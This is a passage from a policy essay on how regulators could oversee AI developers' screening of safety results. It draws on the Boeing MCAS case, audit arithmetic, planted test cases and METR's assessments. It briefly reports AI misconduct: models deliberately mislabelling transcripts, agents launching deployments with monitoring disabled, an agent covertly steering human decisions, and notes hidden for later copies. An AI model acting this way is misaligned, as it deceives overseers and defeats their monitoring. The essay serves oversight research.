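A fixed list of results that need approval leaves the least to argue about. The FDA's device classes work this way, and an AI regulator could similarly require approval for every result that a company uses to justify less monitoring. But new kinds of evidence won't be on the list. A regulator that wrote one a few years ago might not have included signs that an agent leaves hidden notes for later copies of itself.

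The power to call in any result would cover such surprises, as long as the regulator knows the result exists. Developers could keep a register with a line or two on each result they screen out. The NRC has no such register of the changes that nuclear plants screen out.

Lawmakers have started to set up outside verifiers. Pistillo and colleagues cite SB 813, a California law on independent verification organisations that the governor approved in September 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act would also use such bodies. Bodkin and colleagues, one of whom has called elsewhere for government-licensed private regulators, acknowledge that there are only a few leading AI companies and that verifiers mostly depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation. A verifier with three clients could lose a third of its income if it refused to approve one client's result. The best protection is probably for someone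 other than the developer to choose the verifier.

### Why a developer and the public would route the same result differently

Self-screening can go wrong even if everyone is honest and agrees on the facts. In the formula from the first section (*q* × *r* × *D* > *c*), the developer and the public can agree on everything except *D*, the damage from deciding wrongly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety result has a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. A reviewer would catch the error half the time, and the review would cost $2 million, mostly through delay. If the error led to a bad release, the developer would lose $100 million and the public would lose $10 billion.

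| Whose loss counts | Expected benefit of the review | Cost | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 2% × 50% × $100 million = $1 million | $2 million | No |
| The public's | 2% × 50% × $10 billion = $100 million | $2 million | Yes |

The developer would send the result only if it expected to lose at least $200 million, which is $2 million ÷ (2% × 50%).

Better estimates of the error rate would not settle this. The review would still be worth $25 million to the public if the true chance of an error were 0.5%, and even at 3% it would be worth $1.5 million to the developer, which would still not submit the result. A research team may have even less reason than the company to submit a result, because a delay disrupts its own project while most of the damage from a bad release falls on others.

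### How Boeing classified MCAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, but it authorises employees of large manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll. The FAA can keep any item for its own engineers or take it back later, so it formally has the power to review any result itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated by adding software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

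Aircraft makers classify each failure by its severity, and the class determines how rare it has to be. A "major" failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which made it easier to justify a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

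That classification relied on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

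MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed two separate signs of an extreme manoeuvre, and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, stopped requiring one of the two signs, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly if the sensor reading stayed high. Boeing kept the failure in the same class after these changes.

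The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA did not give it special attention. The agency's flight test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they did not. FAA engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019.

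By then a 737 MAX had crashed. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had reasons to make MCAS look minor. The House committee found notes from a 2013 meeting where employees warned that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

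The FAA's power to call in the work did little good because the people who might have used it did not know what had changed. Knowing about the change would not have been enough either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept the system of delegation but changed it in several ways:

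- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can alter the plane's flight path without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature.
- The FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and their managers may not interfere with that work.
- A manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

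The disclosure duty works like a short fixed list. Boeing could no longer keep something like MCAS off the list by calling the software a modification. The protection for employees is harder to enforce. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay decisions.

### When an AI system screens first

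Unlike a committee, an AI screener could read every result within minutes and check whether any safety case cites it. It would also have no bonus at stake. But like an AI reviewer, it might share blind spots with the agents that produced the research.

An AI screener might also have aims of its own. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some models deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These simulations do not show how often this would happen in real work, but a screener that labels safety results could do the same. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so a developer would need to make sure agents could not bypass the screener.

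A simple precaution is to let the AI system send results up but never clear them on its own. People would then have to check everything it did not send, which brings back the problem of volume. They might also check those results less carefully because the system had not flagged them. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an automated detection tool. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a small sample, and marking a spot on an image differs from routing research, but the result suggests that even experts can rely too much on a tool.

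The trial described earlier, in which people chose their AI agent's secretly favoured option 86% of the time, is more relevant because it concerned research decisions. It comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic. How alarming the 86% is depends on how many participants would have chosen that option without the agent's influence, which Pistillo and colleagues do not give. The agent changed many decisions if half of them would have chosen it anyway, but few if 80% would have.

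Pistillo and colleagues connect this with an idea from economics. In a 1997 paper, Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision. A manager who always accepts an adviser's proposal has only formal authority. The FAA was in a similar position with MCAS, since it had the right to decide but relied on Boeing's description.

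One remedy would be for a person to answer the screening questions before seeing the AI system's answers, and to send the result for approval if either the person or the system answers yes. This takes more time than checking the system's answers, so a developer might reserve it for results that a safety case already cites.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose a developer produces 1,000 safety results in a month, sends 50 for prior approval and keeps back 950. Two of the 950 are decision-critical. Auditors pick 95 of them, or 10%, at random. The chance that they pick neither critical result is

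(855 ÷ 950) × (854 ÷ 949) ≈ 0.81

so the chance that they pick at least one is about 19%. If the same thing happens every month for a year, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.81¹², or about 92%.

By the end of the year, the auditors will probably know that the screening lets critical results through, but they are much less likely to stop any particular one. The developer will have misrouted 24 results, and the auditors will have seen two or three of them on average. They may see even those too late, because a release can follow within days of the result that justified it.

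These figures assume that the auditors recognise every critical result they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one falls to about 10% in a month and 71% in a year. Auditors could easily miss critical results, because they can't tell what depends on a result if they read it without the safety case. NRC inspectors looked at the steam generator replacement at San Onofre in 2009 and found nothing wrong.

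Auditors can improve their chances of finding a critical result by looking where mistakes are likely. Suppose 150 of the 950 results were close calls, and the auditors take 75 of their 95 checks from that group and the other 20 at random from the remaining 800. If both critical results were close calls, the auditors have a 75% chance of picking at least one. If neither was, the chance falls to about 5%. The random checks are still useful because they can show that the auditors are looking in the wrong place.

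### Planting known cases

Random audits are inefficient mainly because critical results are rare. In the example, the auditors would need more than eight years to find 20 of them. A tester could instead write 20 critical results, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the screener sends up. If the screener sends up 18, its measured success rate is 90%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

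Pistillo and colleagues point out that some US regulators already require tests of this kind. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the tester knows, and face sanctions if they don't take part.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Testing the monitors alone can be misleading. If monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws but reviewers dismiss 20 of those as harmless, at least 20 and perhaps 40 flaws get through. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

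They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for important decisions, to see how often people reject them. This would directly test for the kind of deference seen in the 86% trial.

A high score probably overstates how well screening works, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought of planting. A tester at Boeing might have planted a mislabelled sensor fault, but would have been less likely to invent a harmless-looking change to a system that most of the FAA's engineers had barely heard of. Someone also has to remove the planted results before another team builds on them.

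### Asking people to explain their work

A person can also approve work without understanding it, and the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 address this weakness. An auditor prepares in secret, gives the team short notice and questions it for perhaps 90 minutes. The people responsible must explain how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made their choices. They need only be familiar with the findings and their analysis, and they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since that is often beyond current science.

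At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team must have understood the work when it approved it, so learning the answers the night before the meeting does not count. A pass allows minor gaps, a conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a less important gap, and a failure halts the work. If the meeting is late, the work stops until it takes place. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

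Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Audits on that scale are practical for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but misrouted results may be much rarer. At the rate in the earlier example, two in 950, a 99% chance of finding one would take about 2,100 checks.

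Their evidence that people are paying less attention comes from public software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, even for code with no detectable AI involvement. People still reviewed about 80% of changes to such code, the same share as before, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline. But reviewers may not have been doing less work. Regular contributors were submitting almost three times as much code, so the total number of comments may have stayed about the same or even risen. Work inside AI companies may also differ.

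No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Even a good audit could pass a false result. The engineers behind San Onofre's steam generators might have explained their flow model fluently and still been wrong. A shorter audit could be more useful for routing results. An auditor could ask whoever screened a result which decisions might rely on it and what would happen if it were false. Someone who had accepted an AI system's answer without thinking would probably struggle to answer.

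### What METR could see at Anthropic

An outside verifier can judge only what the company lets it see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of this because Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's list of what it received, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

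METR's own judgement was based on incomplete evidence. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through. METR says its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detail, so the missing information could have changed it again.

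The redactions mentioned earlier affected only what the public could see. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose the removals and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. This is an important safeguard because readers at least know which conclusions they cannot check.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator or a second assessor who has agreed to confidentiality.

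Redaction does not always cause this much trouble. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The report was about the risk that agents inside the companies would misbehave, which may be less commercially sensitive than what makes research faster.

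METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about a classification. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged how far its models had automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

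An outsider with good access can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning. But METR published its view of the July models almost four months later, and Anthropic did not need its agreement to continue. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. NDTV reports that it takes no payment for this work but receives access to their models and free use of them. Its published criticism suggests that this hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't tell whether the criticism would have been harsher if the law had guaranteed METR's access.

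### Penalties for under-classification

A fine could correct the developer's incentive in the earlier example. By keeping the result back, the developer saves the $2 million cost of the review and gives up an expected benefit of $1 million, so it comes out $1 million ahead. The expected fine must be larger than that:

chance of discovery × fine > $1 million

If auditors check 10% of the results and recognise every critical one, the fine has to exceed $10 million. If they recognise only half, it has to exceed $20 million, so a regulator with good auditors can rely on smaller fines. Checking twice as many results would halve both amounts.

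By this measure, the $1 million maximum fine in the 2020 aviation law looks low. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine for each violation would be at most $100,000, although a manufacturer could commit several. Boeing paid a much larger criminal penalty, $243.6 million, in a 2021 settlement over two employees' deception of the FAA about MCAS, but prosecutors acted only after the crashes.

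The fine should apply to the routing mistake, whether or not the result turns out to be wrong. Otherwise a developer that keeps back 50 critical results, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, would expect to pay only one fine. Fining the routing mistake also means the regulator doesn't have to prove that the mistake caused harm, which would be difficult in a case like Olympus's redesigned duodenoscope.

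Very large fines would soon give reviewers too much to read. With a fine of $1 billion and a 10% chance of discovery, the developer in the example would submit any result with more than a 1% chance of being judged critical.

A regulator could instead respond to honest mistakes by auditing more of the developer's results, and keep large fines for companies that hide or misdescribe results. It could take away a developer's right to self-screen after repeated failures. Bodkin and colleagues similarly propose that a team that keeps failing comprehension audits should lose its authority to release anything. They would not punish individuals for a failed audit, and the same rule makes sense for screening. An engineer who fears for her job has a reason to leave her doubts out of the record, and the auditors need that record to find the mistake.
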